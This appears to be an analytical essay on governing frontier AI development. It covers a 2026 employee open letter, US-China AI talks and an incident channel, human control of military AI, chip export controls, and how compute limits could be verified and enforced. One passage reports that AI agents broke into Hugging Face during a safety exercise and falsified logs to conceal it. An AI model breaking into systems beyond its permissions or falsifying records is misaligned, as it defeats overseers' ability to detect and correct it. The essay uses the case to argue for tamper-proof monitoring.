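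In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200, included the chief scientist of OpenAI and, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

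The signatories did not call for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised this choice in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because people could sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature or were unsure that one would ever be necessary. Governments opposed to a test ban could support the seismologists for the same reason. The drawback is that people can endorse the tools without saying when to use them. OpenAI responded that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. The companies know the equipment best, but they would be designing the rules for their own inspection.

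### What governments have promised and what works

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. On September 25, 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would continue the talks, with another exchange by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing confirmed the plan under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

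An incident channel is useful, but it would not monitor compliance. Each government would decide what to report, as states do under the Biological Weapons Convention. Even this modest system needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He also expects them to need dedicated technical staff. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left both the staffing and the response to an alert unclear.

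Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance.

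That promise would be particularly hard to verify. An inspector can count chips, but a record that an officer pressed a button does not show whether the officer made the decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024, also without inspectors, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States has working controls over chips and models, which it built for other purposes. Chinese buyers need American licences for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they may import. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The government has also held back American models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI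 had delayed the full release of another after officials examined what it could do.

These measures count as enforcement capacity because officials can refuse a licence or stop a release. But they do nothing to assure China that American companies are complying with a limit, and officials applied the model restrictions to releases, which come after training. China may also see the chip controls as an attempt to keep it behind, and Bessent defended them partly as a way to maintain the American lead. A verification system that began as an extension of these controls would have trouble gaining China's trust.

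### Who would control the controls

An authority that could remotely monitor and switch off chips would have great power over everyone who depends on them. This is a narrower form of the turnkey problem. A government could use this power to shut down a competitor's industry or an opposition party's data centre, long before anyone tried to build superintelligence. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, so other countries would need permission from two powers with interests of their own. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present race creates more.

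Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large concentrations of chips and use methods that do not expose companies' data. They are especially wary of devices that can enforce a rule as well as detect a violation, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. A simpler precaution is to build devices that cannot shut computers down. A sensor that only measures electricity use cannot turn off a hospital's computers, whoever controls it. The response to a violation would be slower, because someone would then have to persuade the owner to stop or send people who can force them to.

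The danger may also have arrived already. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reports cited by VOA. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a series of actions by itself. Limits on future training could still prevent developers from building more capable models, but they would not have stopped models that had already been trained. Controlling those would require inspectors to monitor every running copy, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. It is hopeless for models that anyone can download. The falsified logs also show why inspectors need records from separate devices that the inspected computers cannot alter.

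Someone would still have to act on a violation. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and action to "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". The United States and China together could probably stop a small country this way. Neither could use force against the other without risking nuclear war, and their economies are so closely linked that sanctions would hurt both. The most credible threat either could make is to leave the agreement and resume training. That is only Iklé's restorative response, and it would put both countries back in the race to develop ASI.

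Even that response has to come quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a gap that small, a few months of undetected training could matter a great deal. If a forbidden run takes three months and inspectors reconcile their accounts once a quarter, they may not discover it until it is finished. Monthly accounts would leave up to two months to respond, if the other government had already decided what to do.
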